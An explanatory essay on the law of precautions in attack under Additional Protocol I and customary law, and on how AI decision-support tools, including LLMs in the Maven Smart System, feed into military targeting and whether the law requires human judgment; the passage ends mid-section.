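# Human judgment and AI targeting support under the law of precautions in attack

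## The duty to take precautions and the military targeting cycle

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict, permits the parties to an armed conflict to attack each other's forces but forbids them to attack civilians. A lawful attack will sometimes kill civilians nearby, so IHL also requires attackers to take precautions, known as precautions in attack. They must check what the target is, choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, hold back when the expected harm would be excessive, and stop if the facts turn out to be different. The main written source of these duties is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949.

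Armed forces meet or fail to meet these duties through a staff process called the targeting cycle, in which intelligence analysts, weapons specialists, lawyers and commanders share the work. Some forces now give part of that work to AI systems, including large language models (LLMs), which are trained to predict text and can search intelligence reports, summarise them and draft the case for a strike. A person still approves each attack, but the value of that approval depends on what the law requires of the people who plan and decide, and on when in the process they do their thinking.

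### Attacks, targets and doubt

The word "attack" has a broader meaning in law than in ordinary speech. Article 49 of *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, as published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". A defender who shells an advancing column is therefore carrying out an attack. Article 49 also applies the rules to strikes from the air or sea against targets on land, including those by bombers, drones and cruise missiles.

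An attacker may strike only military objectives. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". An object's status can therefore change. If a headquarters moves out of a building and a clinic moves in, the building stops being a military objective, even if an old file still lists it as one. A different rule applies to people. An attacker may target combatants, but civilians are protected except while they take a direct part in the fighting.

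Article 50(1) requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian when there is doubt about that person's status. Article 52(3) sets a narrower rule for objects. When there is doubt whether an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a place of worship, house or school, is contributing to military action, attackers must presume that it is not. This presumption does not cover objects with no settled civilian use. Neither article specifies how much doubt triggers its rule.

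### Article 57, clause by clause

**Constant care, Article 57(1).** Parties must take constant care to spare civilians and civilian objects in the conduct of military operations. In *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, Quéguiner (2006), a legal adviser at the ICRC, argues that this opening line creates obligations by itself, although readers often treat it as a preamble. The argument rests on the wording. The later paragraphs concern attacks, whereas this one concerns "military operations", a broader term that includes troop movements, manoeuvres and other things armed forces do with a view to combat. If Quéguiner is right, the duty plausibly extends to work such as building a target database long before anyone has a particular strike in mind.

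Under Article 57(2)(a)(i), those who plan or decide upon an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective, that it has no special protection (as a hospital does) and that no other rule in the Protocol forbids the attack. Quéguiner is clear that this is not an obligation of result, so a commander who checks properly and still gets it wrong has not broken the rule. But the commander must be convinced, on all the information at hand, that the target is military. In case of doubt someone has to get more information, and bombing on mere suspicion is itself a violation. Quéguiner's example comes from Iraq in 2003, when American forces struck buildings on evidence that some senior figure was inside, without firm knowledge of who it was. Quéguiner argues that if the justification for an attack is a particular person's presence, the attacker needs to know that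 person's name and function.

According to the commentary, the information must also cover the target's surroundings, because an attacker cannot estimate civilian harm without knowing who lives nearby. The commentary also states that if time passes between planning and strike, the attacker must update the information and confirm that the nature of the target has not changed.

**Means and methods, Article 57(2)(a)(ii).** The same people must take all feasible precautions in choosing how to attack, with a view to avoiding civilian harm "and in any event to minimizing" it. This covers the timing, direction and place of an attack as much as the weapon. Allied air forces in the Second World War bombed factories in occupied countries on days and at hours when the workers were away. In the 1991 Gulf War, commanders advised pilots to attack urban bridges along their length, so that a bomb released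 too early or too late would fall in the river and not on houses. The choice of weapon is more contested. Most legal writing that Quéguiner surveys leaves it to the attacker, subject to proportionality. Some writers add that a duty to use precision weapons would hold rich armies to a stricter law than poor ones. Quéguiner answers that "feasible" already ties the standard to each party's means. No state has to buy the most precise weapons available, but a state that has them must use them where this is practically possible.

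Article 57(2)(a)(iii) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to refrain from launching it if it may be expected to cause incidental civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". This is the rule of proportionality, and Article 51(5)(b) uses the same wording to classify such an attack as indiscriminate. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so the lawfulness of the decision depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, not on the actual casualties. The clause does not include the word "feasible", which makes sense because a commander can always decide not to attack.

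Under Article 57(2)(b), attackers must cancel or suspend an attack once they realise that its target is civilian or specially protected, or that the harm would be excessive. In April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, planners who had already struck a convoy several times began to doubt that it was military. They halted the operation for more than twenty minutes, sent a slower aircraft to look, learned that civilian vehicles were mixed in, and called off the remaining attacks. Quéguiner credits them for acting on the doubt, but adds that this does not settle whether they should have had it before the first strike.

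**Warnings, Article 57(2)(c).** The attacker must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, "unless circumstances do not permit". This is the oldest of the duties and appears in the Lieber Code, the Union army's rules from the American Civil War. Attackers who give no warning usually cite the need for surprise. A warning can fail because it comes too late for people to leave, or so early that they stop believing it. For example, NATO warned the Yugoslav authorities about the Belgrade broadcasting building on 12 April 1999 but bombed it on 23 April. Civilians who stay behind after a warning do not become targets, and the attacker still owes them every other precaution.

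Under Article 57(3), when attacking any of several military objectives would give a similar advantage, the attacker must choose the one that can be attacked with the least danger to civilians. If cutting a transmission line in open country would give a similar advantage to destroying a telephone exchange in town, the attacker must cut the line.

The article ends with a separate provision requiring "all reasonable precautions" in operations at sea or in the air, and a statement that nothing in the article authorises an attack on civilians.

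### What "feasible" means, and who the reasonable commander is

The meaning of "feasible" determines which precautions an attacker must take, and states disagreed over how to define it. When the United Kingdom signed the Protocol, it declared that the word meant what was practicable in all the circumstances at the time, including those relevant to the success of military operations. Critics thought this allowed states to put military interests first. On ratifying, the United Kingdom added humanitarian considerations to its declaration. Belgium, Spain and Italy adopted the same reading, and states wrote it into the 1996 rules on mines and booby-traps. Under the now settled definition, a precaution is feasible if it is practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations.

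What that standard requires depends on the attacker's resources. Quéguiner accepts that no party must own sophisticated reconnaissance equipment, but holds that each must systematically use the most effective means reasonably available to it. A state is not responsible for a mistake made despite all feasible precautions, but it is responsible for a negligent one. A committee that reviewed the 1999 bombing for the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) added that a system of precautions that has worked in a very high percentage of cases is not necessarily inadequate because of a small number of failures. Quéguiner accepts this with a qualification that is important for any tool that works most of the time: investigators must still examine the individual incident, and repeated failures oblige the force to change its precautions.

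The "reasonable commander" standard comes from case law and legal writing; the phrase does not occur in Article 57. In 2000 the same ICTY committee proposed that military advantage be weighed against civilian lives as a "reasonable military commander" would weigh them, because a human rights lawyer and an experienced officer would probably weigh the two differently. In 2003 an ICTY trial chamber, judging the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. This test protects commanders from being judged in hindsight, but not if they ignored information they had, because it requires reasonable use of that information.

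### Whom the duties bind

The three duties in Article 57(2)(a) fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The phrase is plural and includes planners, so it binds more people than the final approver. Quéguiner observes that in the great majority of cases planners and commanders rely on indirect information from intelligence and reconnaissance services, and concludes that there is a level of responsibility for each link in the chain. The intelligence service is responsible for unreliable information. The commander need not have personal knowledge of the target, but is responsible if incompetence, negligence or bad faith leads to a wrong decision despite good intelligence.

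The treaty does not specify who must cancel or suspend an attack, and Quéguiner reads the duty as a personal obligation on every member of the armed forces who learns something the planners did not know. A pilot who sees a red cross on the roof of a supposed command post must break off the attack and report. Proportionality is harder to judge because a single tank crew cannot know what advantage the wider operation seeks. Quéguiner thinks some writers go too far in concluding that crews may therefore trust the plan, and argues that a crew that finds fleeing civilians sheltering under the bridge it has orders to destroy must at least pause and ask for confirmation.

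CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*, a reference page from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, calls all these duties "active precautions", as lawyers sometimes do. "Passive precautions" are the defender's duties under Article 58, such as keeping military sites away from crowded areas. Article 57 still binds the attacker if the defender ignores those duties. Lawyers dispute whether Article 57 also requires a human being to make the judgments it describes.

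### States outside the Protocol

More than 170 states are parties to Additional Protocol I, but the United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign. In a war among those three, Article 57 does not apply as treaty law. The attacker's duties come instead from customary international law, which arises from the general practice of states and binds them without ratification.

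The usual guide to that custom is a study the ICRC published in 2005. Henckaerts, one of its two editors, lists the study's rules in a summary article, and Rules 15 to 21 follow Article 57 closely. They cover constant care (15), verification (16), means and methods (17), assessing proportionality (18), cancelling or suspending (19), warning (20) and choice of objective (21). In *Precautions in Attack*, the study's chapter on the subject, Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012) find that state practice establishes Rule 15 as custom. Henckaerts lists Rules 15 to 20 as applying in both civil wars and wars between states, and Rule 21 as "arguably" applying in both.

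The customary rules do not match the treaty exactly. They address "each party to the conflict", while the treaty addresses those who plan or decide on attacks. Rule 18 expressly requires parties to do everything feasible to *assess* the expected harm, which the Protocol leaves implicit in the duty to refrain from disproportionate attacks. Rule 19 requires a party to do everything feasible to cancel an attack that proves unlawful, while Article 57(2)(b) requires cancellation without the "feasible" qualifier. Rule 14, however, keeps the unqualified ban on disproportionate attacks. Henckaerts lists the scope and application of proportionality among the points on which the law remains unclear.

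The US government objected to parts of the study's method in 2006, so the ICRC's list cannot simply be taken as the US view. The source for that view is the Department of Defense's Law of War Manual, first issued in June 2015. The department's *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual* announced the current edition, which Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, dates to 31 July 2023. This was the third update, and according to Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, it revised the section on assessing information in attacks and added one on feasible precautions to verify that targets are military objectives.

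The change that drew most attention concerns doubt about whether a person or object is civilian. Earlier editions of the Manual denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. The current one, according to *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), recognises a presumption that persons and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. An American planner therefore now needs such information before treating them as targets. This brings American practice closer to the Protocol, but a difference remains. The Protocol's rule applies when doubt remains, whereas the Manual's presumption gives way once information "indicates" a military objective, so the size of the difference depends on how strong that indication must be. Voss judged the changes significant as legal interpretation but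 confusing to implement.

### The targeting cycle

Doctrine organises all this by staff task and not by legal clause. American joint doctrine, in the 2018 edition of its targeting manual, *JP 3-60* (2018), divides the work into six phases:

1. *Commander's objectives, guidance and intent.* The commander states what the operation is meant to achieve and what limits apply.
2. *Target development and prioritisation.* Analysts study the enemy as a set of systems, break each system into components (the manual works through a fuel-supply example) and build a file on each candidate target. Intelligence staff vet the file for accuracy, and then a wider group validates the target against the objectives, the law and the rules of engagement. Candidates that pass become target nominations, proposals that the force attack a particular person or object, and go onto a ranked list.
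3. *Capabilities analysis.* Specialists match weapons, fuzes and aim points to each target and prepare a collateral damage estimate, a structured estimate of the civilian harm the strike is likely to cause.
4. *Commander's decision and force assignment.* The commander, or someone with delegated authority, approves the list, and the staff assign units to it.
5. *Mission planning and force execution.* The units plan their missions in detail, make last checks and strike.
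6. *Combat assessment.* Analysts judge what the strike did and whether to recommend another.

The phases overlap, and a target can go through the cycle more than once. NATO uses the same basic cycle, and two reservations that member states attached to *AJP-3.9* (2016), the alliance's targeting doctrine, show how it relates to the law. Germany pointed out that some entries on the no-strike list, the register of entities the alliance has designated as protected, are there for policy reasons, so attacking a listed entity does not always break the law. Equally, a place is not a lawful target just because it is missing from the list. For dynamic targeting only, Italy accepts that positive identification, the confirmation that a target is what the attacker thinks it is, should always happen in phase 5.

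In deliberate targeting, planners take targets they know about in advance through the whole cycle, often over weeks or months. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear too late for that, such as a missile launcher that drives out of a tunnel. The U.S. Air Force's *AFDP 3-60, Targeting*, gives each its own chapter. Dynamic targeting takes place within phase 5 and has its own steps. Operators *find* a possible target, *fix* its location and identity, *track* it, *target* it (which means choosing a weapon, checking restrictions, estimating harm and obtaining approval), *engage* it and *assess* the result. NATO adds an "exploit" step before the assessment. Italy places positive identification in the fix step, which implies that a deliberate target should already be positively identified when mission planning starts.

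### Where each duty arises

The following comparison is based on a side-by-side reading of the treaty and the doctrine. "Phase" refers to a part of the six-phase cycle, and "step" refers to a part of the dynamic sequence inside phase 5.

| Duty | Treaty and customary rule | Deliberate targeting | Dynamic targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant care | Art. 57(1); Rule 15 | All phases | All steps |
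| Verify the target | Art. 57(2)(a)(i); Rule 16 | Mainly phase 2; update in phases 4 and 5 | Find, fix and track |
| Choose means and methods | Art. 57(2)(a)(ii); Rule 17 | Mainly phase 3; details in phase 5 | Target |
| Refrain from a disproportionate attack | Art. 57(2)(a)(iii); Rules 14 and 18 | Estimate in phase 3; decision in phase 4 | Target |
| Cancel or suspend | Art. 57(2)(b); Rule 19 | Mainly phase 5, until the weapon can no longer be diverted | Every step up to and including engage |
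| Warn civilians | Art. 57(2)(c); Rule 20 | Plan in phases 3 and 4; deliver before the strike in phase 5 | Before engage, if circumstances permit |
| Choose the least dangerous of similar objectives | Art. 57(3); Rule 21 | Phase 2, through the ranking; final choice in phase 4 | Target, when there is a choice at all |

In the deliberate column, most of the substantive work comes before the commander's decision in phase 4. By then, analysts have determined what the building is, other specialists have chosen the weapon and estimated the deaths, and the ranking has removed most of the alternatives. The commander can reject any of this, but a commander with a long list works from a file containing what earlier staff thought worth including. If an analyst in phase 2 relied on an old photograph, the approval step won't reveal the problem unless somebody checks the photograph's date.

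Military training reflects this division of labour. The student guide that the Joint Chiefs of Staff publish for their targeting school sets out separate targeting responsibilities for the joint force commander, the staff and the component commands. Legal writing has paid more attention to the commander than to the analysts. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (2025) tries to correct this by examining how intelligence work informs decisions about whether a target is a military objective, whether the attack is proportionate, and which precautions will be effective.

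In dynamic targeting, the same duties fall within a single phase, and sometimes within minutes. The law allows for this because what is feasible depends on the circumstances, but Quéguiner insists that even an accelerated procedure must leave room for practical precautions. Drawing on a Human Rights Watch investigation, Quéguiner reports that collateral damage assessment in Iraq in 2003 usually worked rather well for targets planned in advance, but that for emerging targets there was no time to make sufficiently precise estimates, and the bombing was often disproportionate.

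## Where language models enter the targeting cycle

Much of the work behind a strike is reading and writing. Analysts go through reports, compare images, look up old files and write summaries. AI targeting support is software that does part of this work. It informs human targeting decisions but does not itself release a weapon. The legal literature calls it an AI decision support system, or AI-DSS. The term covers several different technologies. Press accounts of the 2026 American campaign against Iran often conflated them, making "AI", "Maven" and "Claude" sound like names for one machine that picks targets.

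### The components

*Computer vision* models find objects in satellite or drone imagery. They draw a box around part of the picture and give it a label such as "tank", usually with a confidence score. The American military started with these models. *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), the congressional testimony of the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, describes analysts in 2017 who typically spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video, and models meant to alert them when something of interest appeared. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), the Pentagon's system identified tanks correctly 60 per cent of the time in early tests, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow. Those figures are old, but even a perfect detector would leave the legal question open, because the label "truck"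 does not show whose truck it is or what it is doing there.

*Classifiers* score people or places on features such as phone contacts, movements or visits to an address, and staff compare the score with a threshold. Whoever sets the threshold decides how long the list of suspects will be. The best-known example is Israel's Lavender system, which reportedly marked suspected militants in Gaza. A high score means that someone resembles known fighters in the data, not that anyone observed the person doing anything.

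*Target databases*, which are not AI, hold records of known sites, with each site's coordinates, category and function. Careful staff also record provenance, meaning where each item came from, when someone collected it and who last checked it. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes an intelligence directorate that builds a database of thousands of possible targets, along with no-strike lists. Errors in these records carry over into every other component, and an out-of-date record appears to have led to the American strike on a school in Minab on the first day of the war.

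*Large language models* retrieve, summarise, rank and draft. They work from the input the system gives them, which can include reports and the output of the other components. Their mistakes are harder to spot than a box drawn around the wrong object because they are written in fluent sentences.

There is also a more ordinary kind of software, a *matching algorithm* that pairs targets with available aircraft and weapons.

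### What the software does in each phase

The table matches these components to the six phases of the targeting cycle. It combines American doctrine with public descriptions of current systems, and no single force necessarily does everything it lists.

| Phase | What goes in | What comes out | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives and guidance | Orders, earlier plans, intelligence reports | Summaries of enemy intent and draft courses of action (LLM) | Commander and planning staff |
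| 2. Target development | Imagery, intercepts, stored records, no-strike lists | Labelled objects (computer vision); scores (classifiers); search results, summaries, ranked lists and draft nominations (LLM) | Intelligence analysts, then the staff who vet and validate |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | The target file; positions of friendly forces | Ranked pairings of weapon and target (matching algorithm); text for the file (LLM) | Weapons specialists, collateral damage analysts, lawyers |
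| 4. Commander's decision | The complete nominations | A map display with a short description of each target (partly LLM) | Commander or delegate, legal adviser |
| 5. Planning and execution | Live video, unit positions | Fresh detections (computer vision); routes and timings (matching algorithm) | Mission planners, operators, aircrew |
| 6. Assessment | Imagery from after the strike, damage reports | Damage summaries and new candidate targets (computer vision and LLM) | Assessment analysts |

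Phase 6 feeds back into phase 2, and software has made that loop much faster. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the American system can review damage reports after an attack and produce new target lists within minutes. A mistaken damage report can then lead to another nomination before anyone has examined the report closely.

### One nomination, from record to approval screen

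An LLM can change a file without fabricating anything. Suppose, for example, that a target database holds a record for Site 417, a compound outside a port. An analyst created the record in 2019 and entered the function as "probable repair depot for missile launchers". The last check was in 2021. One of the eleven attached reports, from 2024, mentions that a farming cooperative may have leased the eastern hall.

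A planner asks the system for sites that support missile units along the coast. The LLM turns the request into a search and retrieves forty records, including Site 417. It first *selects* here, because its search terms determine which sites the planner will see. It also picks out the attached reports that best match the request. The report about the lease is mostly about grain and rent, so it matches poorly and the LLM *omits* it. Nobody judged the report unimportant, and it was the one document that could have changed the outcome.

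Meanwhile, a computer vision model has labelled three shapes in last week's satellite image "heavy truck", with a confidence of 0.71. The LLM *rephrases* the label as "recent imagery shows heavy vehicles consistent with launcher support". This is not false, but the label would also fit grain lorries. The words "consistent with launcher support" come from the old record's assumption about the site, and they make the image seem to confirm that assumption.

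Next, the LLM summarizes the material in a hundred words. It *omits* the 2021 date and *rephrases* "probable repair depot" as "repair depot". The planner then asks the LLM to rank the forty sites by their importance to the missile force. Working from its own summaries, it puts Site 417 sixth. Ranking is another way to *select*, because the staff only have time for the top fifteen today. Site 417 would probably have ranked lower if its summary had kept the date and the word "probable".

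The matching algorithm proposes an aircraft and a bomb. Both the algorithm and the collateral damage estimate take the function of the buildings from the file, so the estimate treats the eastern hall as a military workshop. The LLM drafts the nomination, including a paragraph on how the site contributes to military action. The form requires the vocabulary of the legal test, so the LLM rephrases the intelligence in those terms, and the result reads as if someone had already applied the test.

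On the approval screen, the commander sees a map, a yellow box, the proposed weapon and one line of text: "Missile repair depot, active, heavy vehicles seen within 7 days." The LLM selected those facts from the nomination and left out the word "probable", the year 2021 and the lease. The commander would have to open the original record and its attachments to find them.

Human staff have lost caveats in this way since long before LLMs. An analyst who had read the report on the lease might still mention it when the commander asked whether anyone had doubts, but if the search missed the report, nobody in the room will have read it.

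### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System (MSS) combines most of these components in one interface. The fullest public account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon programme to bring AI to military users. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data integration company, took its place. "Maven" still refers to the whole programme, including its computer vision models. MSS is the software platform that displays those models' output alongside other intelligence.

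In 2024 the version at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user works in one interface to select a detected target, compare the available aircraft by time to strike, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result. Stanley told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that this used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

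Much of the gain in speed came from connecting those systems, before any LLM was involved. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used MSS to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Palantir announced only in November 2024 that it would bring Claude, Anthropic's LLM, onto classified networks, so Claude cannot explain the smaller staff. CSIS also repeats an estimate from *Project Maven*, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, that LLMs make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. The estimate comes from an anonymous official and is weaker evidence than the exercises.

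Palantir's documentation describes three LLM tools in MSS. Maven Threads analyses documents that users upload. Maven Agent Studio gives assistants access to an organisation's own information and tools. Maven Logic lets users build and test LLM functions without writing code, so a unit could presumably make its own summariser or ranking tool. If units do this, lawyers and testers will have no single "Claude function" in Maven to examine, and two headquarters could get different summaries of the same record.

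Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that LLMs can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action, and can find patterns across thousands of computer vision detections.

CSIS concludes that MSS can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". The evidence for speed is good. The argument for quality is that MSS lets people validate the labels AI produces, but that is not evidence that they validate them well when the list is long.

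### What Claude reportedly did

Officials speaking on the record have confirmed the use of AI in Iran only in general terms. Admiral Brad Cooper, the CENTCOM commander, said on 11 March 2026 that American forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift through data.

Most of the details come from anonymous sources. The News International's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) carries a *Washington Post* report in which three people familiar with MSS said it was helping to provide real-time targeting and prioritise targets. Two of them said that most parts of the military used Claude, paired with Maven, every day. The Decoder, citing the *Post*, reports that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report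 that CENTCOM used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says the Pentagon was reportedly using AI even to evaluate whether targeting was legal. Five people familiar with the matter said in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Israel's military was also using Maven.

Defense One describes a smaller role for Claude, treating it as an add-on because Maven could already fuse data and assess bomb damage without an LLM. Citing Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, it reports that Claude helps to synchronise other modules and models, rather like a sophisticated interface, and does not directly recommend targets.

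These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The *Post* describes Maven as the system that suggests targets. Suppose an officer asks Claude for the most important radar stations in a province, and Claude queries the database, collects the latest detections and returns a ranked list. One reporter could fairly write that AI suggested the targets, and another that Claude only connected the modules. The difference matters little for the duty to verify, because in both versions the officer reads a list that Claude compiled. The Pentagon has since moved to replace Claude after a contract dispute with Anthropic.

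### The tempo of the Iran campaign

The campaign, which the Pentagon named Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. The official counts of targets struck are as follows:

- **First 24 hours:** more than 1,000, according to General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, in the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*.
- **Just under 100 hours:** nearly 2,000, with more than 2,000 munitions, according to Cooper, as Israel National News reported.
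- **By 11 March:** 5,500, according to CENTCOM.
- **By 6 April, the 38th day:** more than 13,000, in CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026).

American forces hit an average of about 340 targets a day over the 38 days, and about 290 a day after 11 March. Shoker and Dorsey write in *Testing the Limits* that the United States credits AI systems with generating roughly 1,000 targets a day in Iran. That figure matches the number of targets hit only on the first day, which was exceptional. It may be right as a count of targets nominated for attack, but the official totals include only those that American forces hit.

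The totals also do not show when the targets were developed. Caine said that the opening salvos hit hundreds of preplanned targets, so files on them existed before the war. Shafaq News' *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran* (2026) reports that 4,000 of the 13,000 were dynamic targets. The other 9,000 or so presumably went through deliberate planning, some of it perhaps months earlier, so software did not discover all 13,000 targets in 38 days. The older files still needed updating before the strike, however, and on the first day there were more than 1,000 places to check.

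In the May testimony, Stanley credits MSS and the Pentagon's War Data Platform with enabling these strikes and with compressing targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Stanley also says that the time needed to synchronise targeting in CENTCOM's region has fallen "from weeks to hours". The two figures cannot measure the same thing. Seconds are plausible for running a search or matching a weapon to a target, and hours for getting several staffs to agree on a list. Stanley runs the office responsible for MSS and was telling Congress that the investment should grow, so the more dramatic figure calls for some caution.

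### Whether Grok generated 2,000 targets

The most specific official claim about an LLM in the campaign comes from a lawsuit about air pollution. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI, which makes the LLM Grok, over gas turbines that power its data centres. In June 2026 the government asked the court to dismiss the case and attached a sworn declaration by Stanley on Grok's importance to national security.

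*The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), a Department of Justice brief, states that Grok, "through the Department's Maven Smart Systems" (MSS), enabled American forces to deploy over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours. In the declaration, Stanley instead writes that "MSS frontier workflows enabled U.S. forces to deploy over 2,000 munitions" (quoted in full in The Debrief, 2026). But Stanley presents this as an example of "the uses of the Grok Gov Model", the government version of Grok, and ends by crediting that model with "greatly increased operational efficiency".

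Stanley swore that workflows in Maven enabled the strikes and that Grok made operations more efficient. The sentence does not describe Grok as finding, nominating or ranking any target, or use the word "generated". Some press reports went much further. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes* says the military used Grok "to direct thousands of missile strikes", and The Debrief quotes the declaration accurately but also says that Grok fired the missiles. Just Security stays closest to the text, saying that Grok "contributed to workflows" in Maven.

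Even that contribution is hard to measure. Stanley's figure of 2,000 targets in 96 hours nearly matches Cooper's count of everything American forces had struck in just under 100 hours. It therefore looks like the total for the whole campaign up to that point, and it doesn't measure Grok's share of the work.

It is also unclear whether Grok was in Maven at the time. CSIS writes that Anthropic had powered the LLM functions of MSS "to date", and quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, as saying that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor". The declaration could mean that Grok was working alongside Claude in those first four days, in which case the other accounts missed it, or that Stanley used a well-known figure from the campaign to illustrate what Grok could do by June.

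### Decision support and autonomous weapons

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A decision-support system produces a label, a list or a paragraph, and a person must act on that output before any weapon is used. Based on the public evidence, MSS is a decision-support system. Defense One notes that Pentagon policy still requires humans to select all targets.

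Much of the public argument has been about autonomous weapons, an emphasis Shoker and Dorsey consider a mistake. They argue that AI companies' "red lines" against fully autonomous weapons set a low bar and draw attention away from the decision-support tools already in use, which "only nominally preserve human control".

Human control could become nominal, with an officer approving every target a machine selects. The same buildings would fall and the same people would die as if the machine had carried out the strikes itself, only somewhat later. Approval counts as judgment only if the officer might have refused a weaker file. If the commander would have approved Site 417 whether or not the lease appeared on the screen, the approval did nothing to verify the target. Just Security similarly doubts that human control is meaningful when operators approve only the final output and do not examine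 the data, assumptions and intermediate steps behind it. It also cites reporting that Lavender's operators often treated its recommendations as though they were human decisions.

A commander could fairly point out that commanders have always ratified their staff's work without anyone treating the staff as an autonomous weapon, and that the law itself spreads the duties along the chain. This arrangement was tolerable because people had exercised judgment earlier in the process. An analyst had read the reports and decided that the target was a depot, and the commander could call that analyst in. If an LLM chose the reports, condensed them and drafted the case, and the analysts only skimmed the draft, the commander's approval may be the first real human judgment on the target, made by the person in the process with the least information.

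Whether a system really is decision support therefore depends on how people use it as well as on the software. The same MSS screen could follow careful human work or almost none. A high approval rate doesn't distinguish the two, since reviewers should approve most targets on a well-vetted list. It would help to know how often reviewers catch bad nominations, but the total number of targets struck doesn't show that.

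## Whether the law requires a human to make the judgment

If the law requires a person to judge each attack, a commander who approves a good machine-made file without reading it has breached that duty, even if the target really was a missile depot. If the law requires only a sound analysis before each attack, the commander has done nothing unlawful. For more than a decade, lawyers have argued over which of these the law requires, mostly with autonomous weapons in mind, and states have not settled the question.

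### Two readings of Article 57

Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, argues in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020) that Article 57 prescribes an analysis but does not specify who or what must perform it. On Jensen's reading, the duty to verify targets requires a system to be able to tell a military objective from a civilian one. The rule on means and methods applies regardless of the technology used. The duty to cancel requires a system to be able to break off an attack, on evidence from its own sensors or from outside. Jensen finds a demanding engineering requirement in each clause, but no legal bar to a system performing the analysis. Jensen proposes the "best application possible" of the law as the standard, instead of the "best application humanly possible".

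This claim is about what the law would permit if machines were good enough. Jensen accepted in 2020 that technology lacked human-like judgment and holds that no state may field a weapon that cannot apply the precautions.

The American government took a similar position in 2019. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said in a speech Jensen quotes that existing treaties are not meant to enhance human control "as such". Ney saw human control as a useful means of applying the rules, not an end in itself. The legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki goes further, saying that the law's focus on human decision-makers is a product of its history and may need an alternative as times change.

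The ICRC takes the opposite view in its own statement at the start of *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a 2024 report by the researcher Arthur Holland Michel. It says that humans must make legal determinations, such as whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. They may take a computer's output into account, but a technical indicator can never replace their judgment, and responsibility stays with them and their superiors. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that whether a person is a lawful target, or whether harm is excessive, is a qualitative question that depends on context. It says that by giving such questions to planners and commanders, the law presupposes that they are genuinely able to exercise judgment.

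Other governments' positions are less clear. According to Jensen, in 2019 Greece and Germany supported the view that the law requires some human control over selecting and engaging targets. The United Kingdom spoke of a "human-centred approach" but added that direct human involvement in every detailed action may be neither practical nor desirable. It preferred safeguards throughout a weapon's life, from design to use. Jensen concludes that there is no consensus on how much human control the law requires.

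States do agree on a narrower principle, that humans are responsible for legal determinations and that this responsibility cannot pass to a machine. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) cite several international documents for this principle in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. They also find wide acceptance that people must retain some agency in targeting decisions, although states still dispute the exact terms. These positions go somewhat further than Jensen's 2020 account, but they do not amount to a rule that a human must personally weigh each attack.

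### What the wording settles

The textual argument for human judgment starts from the phrase "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The drafters were plainly thinking of people. In the negotiating record that Jensen cites, Switzerland complained that the phrase might give junior personnel a responsibility that belonged to higher ranks, and Austria, the Netherlands, Sweden and Afghanistan raised similar concerns. The states disagreed about which officers would bear this responsibility, but they assumed that it would fall to officers.

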